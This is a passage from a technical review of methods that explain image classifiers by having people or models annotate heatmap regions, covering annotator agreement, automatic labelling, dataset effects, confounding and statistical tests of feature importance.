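At the fine level, more than half of the workers' features had no match, and the workers appeared to have missed about four in ten of the trained annotators' features. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of this gap to vocabulary. For example, the trained annotators wrote "shellfish" and "sauce" where the workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the software failed to match them. By their account, the workers missed only a few small background items, such as lemon and corn. The workers' table included the main expected backgrounds: water for the shark, grass, trees and body parts for the tench, and plates for the lobster.

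This explains the low recall well, since recall rises to 1 when the trained annotators' terms are made coarser, but it explains the low precision less well, since precision only reaches 0.57. Balayn and colleagues left the workers' terms as they were, so a worker's "dorsal fin" still had to match "shark". Some of the unmatched features are therefore probably correct. The figures don't show how many, but someone could find out by comparing the two lists by hand.

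Differences in vocabulary can also distort the scores. "Lobster claw" appears in 80% of the lobster pictures and has a V of 0.85. If annotators had written "pincer" half the time, and the clustering had kept the two words apart, each would have appeared in 40% of the pictures and scored only 0.55. An average error of 0.18 could therefore arise even if everyone saw the same things. That is about seven times the error that Balayn and colleagues found when they changed the pictures and kept the annotator, so a user would gain more from consistent wording than from a few hundred extra pictures.

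The comparison also lacks a baseline, because neither study measured how well two trained annotators agree when they work separately. A precision of 0.48 would be less worrying if a second trained annotator reached only 0.7.

The workers contributed some words that the trained annotators lacked. For example, they distinguished the shark's caudal fin from its dorsal fin, while the trained annotators wrote only "fin". Balayn and colleagues also count species names such as "muskellunge", "carp" and "tench" as expert knowledge. Only tench is one of the three classes, so some of these names are probably mistakes. The trained annotators made a similar mistake when they called the tench a trout. A wrong name doesn't affect the score if everyone uses it, but three names for one fish would split its pictures among three columns.

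Workers rated each part of the task between 3.1 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (difficult). Few covered every bright area, which is one reason to give each picture to three people.

It is doubtful that the crowd is cheaper than a trained annotator, although Balayn and colleagues present it that way. Annotating 300 pictures took the crowd 42 hours of paid work, which would cost 420 dollars at a hypothetical wage of 10 dollars an hour. A trained annotator who finished in three to five hours would be cheaper at any wage below 84 dollars an hour. The crowd makes more sense when no trained person is available, or when thousands of pictures have to be ready within a few days.

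Soilis compares the three to five hours with TCAV, which took about two hours of computing for one question about one class, not counting the time to collect example pictures. Developers can use a finished feature table to answer thousands of questions. However, the annotations describe one classifier's heatmaps, so after retraining the classifier, a developer has to produce new heatmaps and pay someone to describe them.

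### Letting software build the table

The segmentation software that the Delft studies rejected was too coarse to pick out a stripe or a light. More recent software can separate smaller parts.

Xu, Dhanani and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration of VCR*, build a similar table without annotators. Their system, VCR, looks for situations in which an object detector makes mistakes. An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds and names it. VCR first cuts each picture into pieces, which can be whole objects or parts of them, using Segment Anything, a general segmentation model from Meta. It then turns each piece into a list of numbers using a version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a fitting description get similar numbers. Finally, it groups similar pieces from the whole collection using k-means and gives each group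 the closest label from a prepared list.

Each row of the finished table represents one of the detector's boxes, paired with the correct box. The columns count the pieces of each concept that overlap it, and extra columns record the box's size, shape and number of overlapping neighbours. The Apriori algorithm, which SEFA also uses, then searches for combinations with unusually low accuracy, such as three pieces of "person", no "car" and three to five overlapping boxes.

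VCR counts every piece that overlaps a box enough, whether or not the detector was sensitive to it, because it doesn't use a saliency map. *VISLIX* (2025) describes the consequence in a related tool, ConceptSlicer, which grouped all the pictures containing a motorbike, even where the motorbike had nothing to do with the detection. To adapt VCR to SEFA's purpose, one could keep only the pieces that a heatmap highlights and replace the detector's errors with the classifier's predicted label.

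*VISLIX* mentions cases where one automatic label covers different kinds of object and others where one object has several labels. SECA's clustering of the paid workers' words had both problems. Xu and colleagues accept that their labels can be noisy or wrong, and let users merge groups or rename them, for instance from "pavement_3" to "sidewalk". Correcting labels this way takes far less time than describing every picture, because one correction applies to the whole group. Users can also change the number of groups, but this changes the level of detail for all concepts at once, so they can't split the lobster into parts while leaving the background coarse.

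Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, do without regions altogether. They studied ResNet18, a convolutional network, on ten classes of animals and vehicles. Just before it chooses a label, the network represents a picture as 512 numbers, written here as z. Hu and colleagues fitted a conversion

r(z) = Mz + d

that brings these numbers as close as possible to CLIP's numbers for the same picture. M is a grid of weights and d a fixed shift. They could then compare the converted picture with CLIP's numbers for words. "Metallic" beats "ears" in a picture if r(z) is more similar to the captions about metal than to those about ears. With 18 concepts there are 324 such comparisons, and the researchers recorded how often each one held for a class.

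For trucks that the network labelled correctly, most of the expected comparisons held, but "metallic" often failed to beat "tail", and "text" often failed to beat "tail" or "horns". Hu and colleagues conclude that the network has trouble recognising text and telling metal from tails. The failures could also come from how CLIP represents those words, or from the conversion, which leaves about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's numbers unexplained. In SEFA, a reader can check each word against the box beside it, but this method provides no boxes. The picture collection includes human labels for the same 18 attributes, which would have allowed a direct check, but Hu and colleagues used them only to decide which concepts belong to which class.

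### How well models describe details

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, could be shown a heatmap and asked for elements and attributes, as people were in the Delft studies. The result would depend on how well the model recognises small visual details.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested this with questions about photographs of birds. The results for InternVL3, an open model, varied widely by type of attribute:

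| Attribute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length (of the bill) | 71% |
| Size | 53% |
| Pattern | 50% |
| Colour | 47% |
| Shape | 31% |

Accuracy differed widely between body parts, which the averages don't show. The model identified the colour of the eye correctly in 85% of cases, the colour of the wing in 30% and the shape of the tail in 10%. It was also less accurate with narrower categories. In multiple-choice questions, it distinguished birds from insects almost every time but chose the right species within a genus only 61% of the time.

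These figures probably understate how well the model would do on Soilis's vehicles, because an orange stripe on an ambulance is easier to describe than the shape of a bird's tail. They also come from a version with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Yu and colleagues found that newer models had improved more on pattern and length than on colour and shape. This is a drawback for a feature table, since colour is one of the attributes annotators record most often.

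The models often distinguished things in specialised images that they couldn't name. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of Qwen3.0-VL, another open model, and it identified 96% of the objects in a collection of remote-sensing images. When they asked the model multiple-choice questions instead, it answered 71% correctly. This supports dividing the work as VCR does, with software grouping similar patches and a person naming the groups.

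*Same or Not?* (2025) tested detailed visual comparisons and found that people still had a clear advantage over open models. Only four people took part, however, and each answered 20 questions per dataset. Ordinary annotation is a different task, and human labels have faults there too.

In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models the instructions that human annotators had received for 67 privacy-related attributes. The models judged whether each attribute was present in each of 8,000 pictures. They rarely missed an attribute that people had marked, but they also marked many that people hadn't. For each of five attributes, two people then checked 50 pictures in which all three models had marked the attribute and the human annotator hadn't. The models were right in 70% of these pictures for spectators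 and 64% for age group, but only 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender. Many of their mistakes involved statues, drawings, dolls or animals.

Using models as annotators therefore reduces omissions but can add false positives. A person who describes a picture in free text may forget the ear, which leaves a false 0 in the table. A model that has to answer a separate question about every column can't skip one, but it may answer yes too often, and this can lower V more than forgetting does. In the earlier example of long hair, V was 0.51. It falls to 0.44 if an annotator overlooks a fifth of the cases, and to 0.37 if a model wrongly adds long hair to a fifth of the pictures without it. The second drop is larger because more pictures lack long hair than have it.

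Asking about every column also requires a predefined list of features, which Soilis wanted to avoid. As a compromise, people could describe the first 50 pictures freely, and a model could check the rest against the resulting list. A full table of 78 elements and attributes for 300 pictures would require 23,400 questions. Hrynenko and colleagues asked each model 536,000 questions on a single consumer graphics card, so this would take little computing.

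A more serious problem is that a model may label what is expected in an image rather than what is there. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, used a vision-language model as a rater alongside human annotators. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. In the fifth, which used altered pictures of baseball bats, the annotators no longer recognised a bat in 114 stick-like objects, but the model labelled 53 of them as clear bats. Yu and colleagues similarly found that misleading words in a question could override the visual evidence more easily than damage to the picture could.

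This could affect a feature table directly. If a model recognises an ambulance, it may report a flashing light where the heatmap highlights only a pale smudge on the roof. Such errors would occur mainly in pictures of ambulances, so the statistical tests wouldn't remove them. People also make this mistake, and the trained annotators may have made it with partly highlighted hair. Hiding the predicted label wouldn't prevent it. Showing the model only the highlighted patch would help, but some patches would then be impossible to identify.

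None of these tests used heatmaps, so they give only indirect evidence about how a model would perform as an annotator in SEFA or SECA. A direct test would need little new human annotation, since people have already described 800 pictures for each of Soilis's four classifiers. A model could describe the same heatmaps, and a person could check a sample of the disagreements between the model's descriptions and the existing ones, as Hrynenko and colleagues did. Resampling the model's own table wouldn't be enough, because a model that makes the same mistake in every ambulance picture would still produce very stable scores.

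## Studies of labelled image collections

SEFA and SECA record only what annotators see in the highlighted parts of an image. Other researchers have people label whole images without heatmaps, then relate the labels to a classifier's predictions or errors. This removes the heatmap as a source of mistakes. If SmoothGrad fails to highlight an ambulance's flashing light, the light still gets a 1 in the table of labels, and a 0 means that the light wasn't visible or that the annotator overlooked it. The same table can also be used for many classifiers, because the labels don't depend on any network's heatmaps.

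The disadvantage is that features the classifier ignores enter the table too. The score of 0.49 calculated earlier for an unused time stamp follows from a general formula. For two equally common classes and a classifier with accuracy a on each, whose mistakes have nothing to do with the feature,

V(predicted label) = (2a − 1) · V(true class).

When a classifier is 95% accurate, a feature with a V of 0.5 for the true class has a V of 0.45 for the predicted label, even if the classifier never uses that feature. We can learn more about the classifier from its errors, where the predicted label differs from the true class.

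### Sixteen factors and 2,200 classifiers

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) collected human labels for all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and 12,000 from its training set. An annotator saw each image beside three typical ones from the same class and ticked which of 16 factors made it different. The factors include pose, background, colour, texture, lighting, and whether another object blocks the view. The typical images were those that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had classified correctly with the most confidence.

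One trained person labelled each image, after several reviewers had checked the quality on a subset. Annotators also described the main difference in their own words, which let the researchers check their list of 16 factors. The 20 most common one-word answers, such as "close-up" and "grass", each fitted one of the factors.

Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the validation images and background for 71%, since two photographs rarely share either. To find the main difference, software compared the annotator's written description with the ticked factors and kept the closest match. This changed the counts a great deal:

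| Factor | Images with the factor ticked | Images with it as the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 |
| Object blocking the view | 219 | 80 |

The measure is an error ratio:

error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (error rate on all images)

A factor's error ratio is its share of the misclassified images divided by its share of all images. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference to the error rate. A factor present in 80% of images can't have a ratio above 1.25, because its share of the errors can't exceed 100%, so it makes sense to use only the main factor.

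A vision transformer with 84% accuracy misclassified about a third of the images labelled with texture, blocked views or subcategory (an unusual type or breed within the class), compared with 16% of images overall. The ratios of these features' error rates to the overall rate were between 2.02 and 2.11. Some of the estimates are rough. For blocked views, which had only 80 images, a ratio of 2 has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.6.

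Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses in all of them, whatever their architecture or training method. Models with similar overall accuracy also had similar accuracy on each factor. This makes the labels less useful for explaining any one classifier, because if nearly every network fails on the same pictures, the ratios may mainly show which pictures are difficult.

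Some of these pictures may also have the wrong label. When the researchers compared ImageNet's original labels with a later, corrected set, the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the models did worst. A classifier's correct answer on an unusual texture can therefore count as an error because the original labeller made a mistake. A factor such as darkness will also have a high ratio, even if it does no harm, when it is common in a class that is difficult anyway. The researchers partly address this by reporting results for 17 broad groups of classes. For example, the transformer's errors on snakes were associated with blocked views, and its errors on dogs with differences between breeds.

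Comparing classifiers on the same labelled images avoids much of this difficulty, since wrong labels and hard classes affect them all. Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the random seed and the strength of one kind of image alteration. Randomly changing the colours of training images lowered the error ratios for colour and for dark images but raised the ratio for pose, which they describe as a surprising loss of robustness.

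Part of that rise may come from the way the shares are calculated. Each image has at most one main factor, so the factors' shares of the errors must add up to a fixed total. If colour's share falls, other shares have to rise, even if the network makes no more mistakes on unusual poses than before. The error rate for pose would show whether the network got worse at handling them.

Later studies rely less on human annotators. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested six classifiers on generated images labelled for attributes such as size, lighting and style. Again, models with similar overall scores had similar scores on each attribute, and most did poorly on size, texture, style and viewpoint. Small objects caused serious problems only in the hardest images, many of which contained numerous tiny ones, a pattern that a single yes-or-no label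 for "small" would have hidden.

*HiBug2* (2025) uses a language model to propose the attributes of the main object, the background and the overall image. The model also predicts which combinations of attributes are likely to make one class look like another, so developers can test for such errors before they have seen any.

### Terms that specialists already use

In medicine, much of the vocabulary already exists. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* defines semantic features as the terms radiologists use to describe the shape, margin and other properties of an area of interest. For example, a "spiculated" lung nodule has lines radiating from its edge. Many of these terms have grades, such as none, slight and deep, whereas SEFA's binary table would have only 0 and 1.

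In *Explaining Deep Features Using Radiologist-Defined Semantic Features and Traditional Quantitative Features*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2019) tried to match such terms to "deep features" in a neural network. A deep feature is the output of one unit in the network's last hidden layer, and it has no name of its own. A radiologist with seven years' experience scored 20 semantic features on scans of 185 lung nodules, 58 of which later proved cancerous. The researchers took deep features from Vgg-S, a network trained on everyday photographs, and from a small network of their own trained on lung nodules.

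They first found 13 semantic features from which a separate program, a random forest, classified 83.78% of the nodules correctly. They then replaced each semantic feature in turn with the deep feature most correlated with it, then with the top two, and so on up to five. If the accuracy returned to exactly 83.78%, they counted those deep features as "explained". By this standard, nine semantic features and three computed measurements explained 26 deep features in Vgg-S and 12 in the smaller network.

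This test is very easy to pass. An accuracy of 83.78% means that 155 of 185 nodules were classified correctly, and removing spiculation without replacing it still left 154 correct. The deep feature that "explained" spiculation therefore only had to recover one nodule. Removing any one of the nine semantic features lost between one and four correct classifications.

The correlations are better evidence, but they vary from about 0.15 to 0.71. If Vgg-S's 3,844 usable deep features were independent, the highest correlation expected by chance among 185 nodules would be about 0.27. The correlation of 0.71 for "vascular convergence", in which blood vessels converge on the nodule, is clearly not due to chance, but those of about 0.21 for fibrosis around the nodule could easily be. Paul and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, but in their worked example, about cavities in the nodule, they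 multiplied the p-values by two, not by the thousands of features searched. The example would have passed the stricter correction too.

A network's deep features can correlate with an annotated feature that the network doesn't see. The smaller network received an image cropped to the nodule, which would hardly ever have shown other nodules. Yet two of its deep features "explained" whether the same lobe of the lung contained other suspicious nodules. The correlations were only about 0.19, so they may reflect chance, or some property of the visible nodule that is more common when there are others nearby.

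A network may have learned what a radiologist's term describes even if the two correlate only moderately. *Associations between radiologist-defined semantic and automatically computed radiomic features* (Yip, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared radiologists' scores for 258 lung tumours with 57 measurements that software calculated from the scans by fixed formulas. The correlation between the radiologists' score for a tumour's contour and its calculated roundness was only −0.57, although both describe nearly the same thing. The correlation is negative because a higher contour score means a less regular shape. Radiologists had to choose one of four grades, which loses detail, and their judgement was presumably inconsistent at times, so even a deep feature that measured roundness perfectly would correlate no more strongly with their scores.

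### How well experts agree

Disagreement between experts limits how strong an association can look. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several readers beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of readers who agree, and Pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

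Two studies from 2026 each measured agreement among nine readers. In *Semantic CT features and differentiation model* (Kalsi, Linton-Reid and colleagues, 2026), radiologists from specialist centres assessed eight features on 30 chest scans, and kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.89. In *Assessment of high- and low-risk histopathologic subtypes of basal cell carcinoma* (Liang, Shahrouki and colleagues, 2026), dermatologists assessed 249 skin tumours using a manual that defined every feature, and kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.68.

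The effect on Cramér's V is easy to estimate. Suppose that readers use a term equally often and that their mistakes are independent of one another and of the classifier's prediction. One reader's labels will then give a V of about √κ times the true value. The last column shows the result for features whose true V is 0.5:

| Feature | Study | Kappa | V from one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity in a lung tumour | Kalsi and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.47 |
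| Ulceration, seen without a dermatoscope | Liang and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Spiculation | Kalsi and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Emphysema (damaged air sacs) | Kalsi and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lobulation (a wavy outline) | Kalsi and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Blood vessel leading into the tumour | Kalsi and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.23 |

A ranking by V therefore favours features that are easy to recognise. A cavity could rank well above lobulation even if both mattered equally to the classifier. Having several experts label each image would reduce the problem, as would reporting kappa beside V.

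A feature can still be useful when agreement on it is low. In the main part of their study, Kalsi and colleagues compared 299 new lung cancers with 350 tumours that had spread from an earlier cancer elsewhere. Readers recorded emphysema in 69% of the first group and 27% of the second, a V of about 0.42. Readers agreed almost perfectly on cavities, but the V for cavities was about 0.12. Two radiologists assessed each of these scans and a third settled disagreements, so the labels were probably more reliable than one person's.

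Agreement also depends on who the readers are. In *A CT-based deep learning model for preoperative prediction of spread*, two radiologists assessing lung tumours reached a kappa of 0.87 for lobulation and 0.95 for spiculation, far above the figures for nine readers. Two people who work together may have developed similar reading habits. A new team would probably be wise to expect the lower figures until it has measured its own agreement.

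Equipment can also affect how clearly a feature shows. In *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, 20 raters judged how clearly seven dermatoscopes, which magnify and light the skin, showed structures in 61 skin lesions. The estimated chance of a high visibility rating was 61% with one device and 14% with another. If a hospital with the better device also treats more cancers, a feature could be associated with cancer because of where the picture was taken.

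These lung and skin studies relate the labels to diagnoses, so they provide no direct evidence about a classifier. For example, Liang and colleagues found that ulceration was associated with high-risk tumours, but this doesn't show that their neural network responds to ulceration. They could test whether it does without new annotation by replacing the tumour type with the network's prediction, because the network had classified the same 249 images. This would give a table much like SEFA's.

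Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built a larger resource for this purpose, *SkinCon*. A dermatologist marked which of 48 clinical terms, such as "plaque" and "ulcer", applied to each of 3,230 images from one public collection and 656 from another, Diverse Dermatology Images. *DermETAS-SNA LLM* (2025) uses these labels to train part of a skin-disease system.

The reported agreement is high but hard to interpret. One dermatologist accepted 97.6% of the labels on 323 images, but reviewing existing labels tests for wrong labels, not missing ones. Others labelled 956 images independently and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. Most terms apply to very few images, so it is easy to agree that a term is absent. Two people assigning terms at random, as often as the original dermatologist did, would agree on whether a term applies roughly 92 to 93% of the time. If the 94% includes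 agreement that a term is absent, it is barely better than chance. Kappa for each term would show how far the agreement exceeds chance.

Daneshjou and colleagues used the labels to study DeepDerm, a classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. They trained a small detector for each of 22 terms on DeepDerm's internal activity, then calculated which terms would have to be more or less present to change a wrong prediction. For one malignant lesion that DeepDerm had classified as benign, more ulceration or visible small blood vessels would have moved the prediction towards "malignant".

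A direct test of the labels could not have examined either feature properly, because 13 of the 656 images on which the researchers tested DeepDerm show an ulcer and only five show these blood vessels. Even if DeepDerm classified all five as malignant, V would be at most 0.09 when the two predictions are equally common. A direct test needs enough labelled examples among the images being explained, but researchers can train a detector for a term on one collection and apply it to another.

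When Daneshjou and colleagues used the detectors to build a more transparent classifier, "scar" counted as evidence that a lesion was benign. But recurrent skin cancers can grow beside a scar from earlier surgery, and the researchers suspect that the images included few such cases. If so, a table of the same labels would also include few of them.

### How the choice of images changes the explanation

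Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much an explanation depends on the labelled images. They explained the same classifier, a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, with each of two collections in which people had already labelled objects and parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

Their simplest method is close to a feature table without heatmaps. It takes the human labels for each image and fits a weighted sum of them to the classifier's prediction, with a penalty that removes most of the labels. It trains no concept detectors, so its results apply to direct tests of labels. The features with the largest weights differed widely:

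| Predicted scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The classifier was the same in each row, so the differences come from the images and their labels. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. If many of Pascal's dogs are in fields, "dog" will help predict the label "cornfield" whether or not the classifier responds to dogs. Pascal probably has few hockey arenas. If so, its explanation for that label describes unrelated pictures that the classifier mistook for hockey arenas.

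Methods that analyse the network's internal activity had the same problem. NetDissect names individual units after the concepts that activate them. Of the 123 units that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, 60 received very different names from the two collections. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. They also tested TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in that activity. The directions obtained from the two collections for the same concept had an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, although each direction recognised the concept well in its own collection.

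Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the classifier's training images. SEFA does this by sampling from the classifier's collection. The ranking then describes the classifier's behaviour on those images, so a hospital or city with different images would need a new table.

An existing collection also limits the explanation to the labels its annotators recorded. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this criticism of concept detectors, which can find only concepts the researchers were already looking for. In *FaCT* (2025), networks consistently responded to grass, a helmet and a floral dress in pictures whose annotations included none of them. For a minivan, the network's concepts included the windows, which the annotators had not labelled separately. Free-text annotation reduces this problem.

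### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises a bed and predicts "bedroom" from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that this makes little sense if beds are harder for a network to recognise than bedrooms. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a network's internal features and scored them by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it. They adjusted the score so that rare and common concepts could be compared.

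The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for the scenes that researchers explain with those concepts. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43%, while the five concepts that explained it ranged from 40% for "toilet" to 10% for "screen door".

Testing labels directly against predictions doesn't require a network to detect the labelled concept, so the test can still be computed when the concept is hard to learn. But that difficulty makes it less plausible that the classifier relies on the concept. If a shower can't be detected from any of a network's internal features, an association between the label "shower" and the prediction "bathroom" probably comes from the rest of the room.

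However, a low score doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept. The detector may have had too few examples or incomplete labels, and a classifier can use showers that are large and clear while missing most other showers. Researchers with access to the network could still run this check on the highest-ranked features in a SEFA table and be suspicious of any that fail.

### How many concepts people can use

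Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 online participants to use explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or a set of example images instead. Participants with concept explanations marked which concepts they saw in each of ten images. The page then added up the weights of those concepts to give a score for each of four scenes, and participants guessed which scene the classifier had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
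|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| Example images | – | 12 seconds | 60% |

The predictions in the first three rows are the scenes that scored highest given the concepts each participant had marked. Participants varied widely, so the small advantage over example images could be due to chance. The study design also favoured concepts, because it included only images for which the explanation, given correct labels, led to the classifier's actual prediction.

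When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, where longer ones matched the classifier more often, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. From these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a limit of 32. The evidence for that exact number is limited, since participants did worse on the recognition task with 16 concepts than with 8, and none attempted it with more than 32. They add that developers looking for a fault may accept longer explanations than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

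A top-ten list from SEFA is well within this limit, no matter how many columns the software tested. The recognition results are more relevant to the people who fill in the table. Participants who had 32 concepts to check missed 43% of those present. A dermatologist using SkinCon's form had 48 to check, but also had far more training.

Professional annotators also omit features. Hrynenko and colleagues looked at 523 pictures in which three models had all marked a person's age group and the human annotator hadn't. In 32% of these, the annotator had marked at least six other attributes of a person, so a person was almost certainly visible and the missing age group was probably an oversight. Splitting a long list of features among several annotators, with about eight each, might catch more of the features present, but several people would then have to look at every image.

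## Whether an association shows that the classifier uses the feature

Even if the annotators have overlooked nothing, a high V for "long hair" doesn't show that the classifier uses hair. Balayn and colleagues would conclude that it relies on hairstyle, because the prediction is sensitive to the highlighted pixels, people see long hair there, and pictures with long hair usually get the label "female". All three can be true of a classifier that makes no use of hair. The usual reason is confounding, which means that something else in the pictures affects the prediction and also tends to occur with long hair.

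### A classifier that ignores hair

Take an invented pedestrian classifier that answers "male" exactly when the face is visible and "female" otherwise. Someone runs it on 100 people photographed from behind and 100 photographed from the front:

| View | Long hair | No long hair | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| From behind | 60 | 40 | female for all 100 |
| From the front | 10 | 90 | male for all 100 |

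The classifier labels 60 of the 70 pictures with long hair (86%) as female, but only 40 of the other 130 (31%). That gives a V of 0.52, similar to the scores for long hair in the Delft rankings. χ² is 55, so chance can't explain the difference.

The association between hair length and the predicted label disappears within each view. The classifier labels all people seen from behind as female and all people seen from the front as male, regardless of hair length. If someone edited a picture to shorten the person's hair without changing the view, the prediction would stay the same.

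Soilis may have trained a similar classifier when he kept only images of men from the front and women from behind. "Long hair" scored 0.51 in that experiment, which is about as consistent with a classifier that responds to faces as with one that responds to hair.

Features can also be confounded because one hides another. In one of Soilis's tables for the ordinary pedestrian classifier, "ear" and "neck" are associated with the label "male" (V = 0.24 and 0.21). He points out that long hair usually covers both in pictures of women. Hair, ears and necks would therefore all appear in the ranking even if the classifier used only hair length or only ears.

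### How far the heatmap helps

The saliency map helps protect SEFA and SECA against confounding. If ambulances tend to appear under blue skies but the heatmap doesn't highlight the sky, "sky" never enters the table. This removes many confounded features, at least those some distance from anything the classifier uses.

The defence fails in the invented example. A classifier that checks for a face has to be sensitive to the pixels of the head, which from behind is mostly hair. The heatmap would correctly highlight the hair, and annotators, seeing no face, would write "long hair". Something similar probably happened with the date stamps, where the heatmap highlighted the empty spot where a time would have appeared.

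Heatmaps also spill onto neighbouring objects, as they may have done with the coat beside the printed text. This spillover is most likely to highlight features close to the real cue, which are often also confounded with it because parts of the same object tend to appear together.

Even with a perfect heatmap, annotators would have to choose how to describe the highlighted pixels, as Soilis noted about "long hair". A less obvious example comes from his vehicle results, where the feature most strongly associated with moving vans was "vehicle_under", with a V of 0.30, and "black vehicle_under" scored 0.25. The highlighted pixels might show the chassis, the shadow on the road, or a dark band below something pale. All three descriptions would fit nearly the same pictures, so no statistical test run on the table could distinguish them.

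### Comparing similar pictures

When the confounding feature is in the table, the simplest remedy is stratification, which means testing a feature separately within groups of pictures that have the same value for the confounding feature. In the pedestrian example, the groups are pictures with and without a face, and the association with hair disappears in both.

Stratification works only as well as the annotation. Suppose annotators overlook the face in 20 of the 100 front views. The group with no recorded face then contains those 20 pictures, which the classifier labels "male", and the 100 views from behind, which it labels "female". Long hair appears in two of the 20 front views and 60 of the 100 views from behind. Within this group, long hair has a V of 0.37, so it still looks important after stratification. Oversights of this size are quite possible in a feature table.

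The groups also become too small very quickly. Ten yes-or-no features divide the pictures into as many as 1,024 groups, and the Delft tables have about 300 pictures. Regression avoids this by modelling the prediction as a weighted sum:

prediction = β₀ + β₁ · (long hair) + β₂ · (face) + …

Each weight estimates how much the prediction changes with one feature while the others stay the same. If "male" counts as 1 and "female" as 0, long hair gets a weight of −0.55 when it is the only feature in the sum. When the face is included, the weight for hair becomes 0 and the weight for the face is 1.

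*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions for reading such a weight as a causal effect. A weighted sum must fit the data reasonably well. It must include every relevant feature, since a missing one can distort the other weights. It must also leave out anything that the feature itself affects. The last condition is hard to apply to hair, because long hair covers ears. If the sum includes "ear", the weight for hair misses any effect hair has by hiding the ear. If the sum leaves out "ear", and ears are visible or hidden for other reasons too, the weight for hair may include some of the ears' effect.

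A feature table can't guarantee the second condition either. Annotators record what they can name in the bright areas, but a relevant feature might be a texture nobody has a word for, or the angle of the camera. Still, neither Delft study compared features in this way except with the decision trees, and doing so would need no new annotation.

### Testing importance by betting

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* turns these comparisons into formal tests with known error rates. Each test starts from the null hypothesis that a concept is unimportant and looks for evidence against it. Ŷ is the classifier's score for a class, and Zⱼ is the amount of concept j in a picture. In most of the paper's experiments on photographs, Zⱼ comes from comparing a model's internal numbers for the picture with its numbers for a word. In a feature table, Zⱼ would be 0 or 1.

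- The global hypothesis is that Ŷ is independent of Zⱼ across all pictures.
- The global conditional hypothesis is that Ŷ is independent of Zⱼ once the amounts of all the other concepts are known.
- The local conditional hypothesis concerns one picture. It fixes some of the concepts at the amounts found in that picture, and states that also fixing concept j would leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

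In the pedestrian example, the global hypothesis is false for long hair because the prediction is associated with hair. The global conditional hypothesis is true if "face" is among the other concepts.

The tests work by betting. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains the principle. If someone claims that certain probabilities are correct, a sceptic can buy a bet at the price those probabilities imply. The more the bet multiplies the sceptic's money, the stronger the evidence against the claim. Here the claim is the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth K of 1 and updates it after every round:

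K(t) = K(t − 1) · (1 + v(t) · κ(t))

The stake v and the payoff κ both lie between −1 and 1. In the global test, each round swaps the concept amounts of two pictures. If the concept is unrelated to the score, the real pairings of score and amount look no different from the swapped ones. A formula learned from earlier pictures rates how typical each pairing looks, and the payoff is positive when the real pairings get the higher rating. The conditional test replaces the concept's amount with a random value that is plausible given the other concepts, instead of swapping.

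Under the null hypothesis the average payoff is zero, so the bettor can't reliably make money, and the chance that K ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis once K reaches 20. This limit holds however often someone checks the result, which isn't true of an ordinary p-value. The test would be useful for a feature table, because a team could add pictures one at a time and stop paying annotators as soon as the feature it cares about passes.

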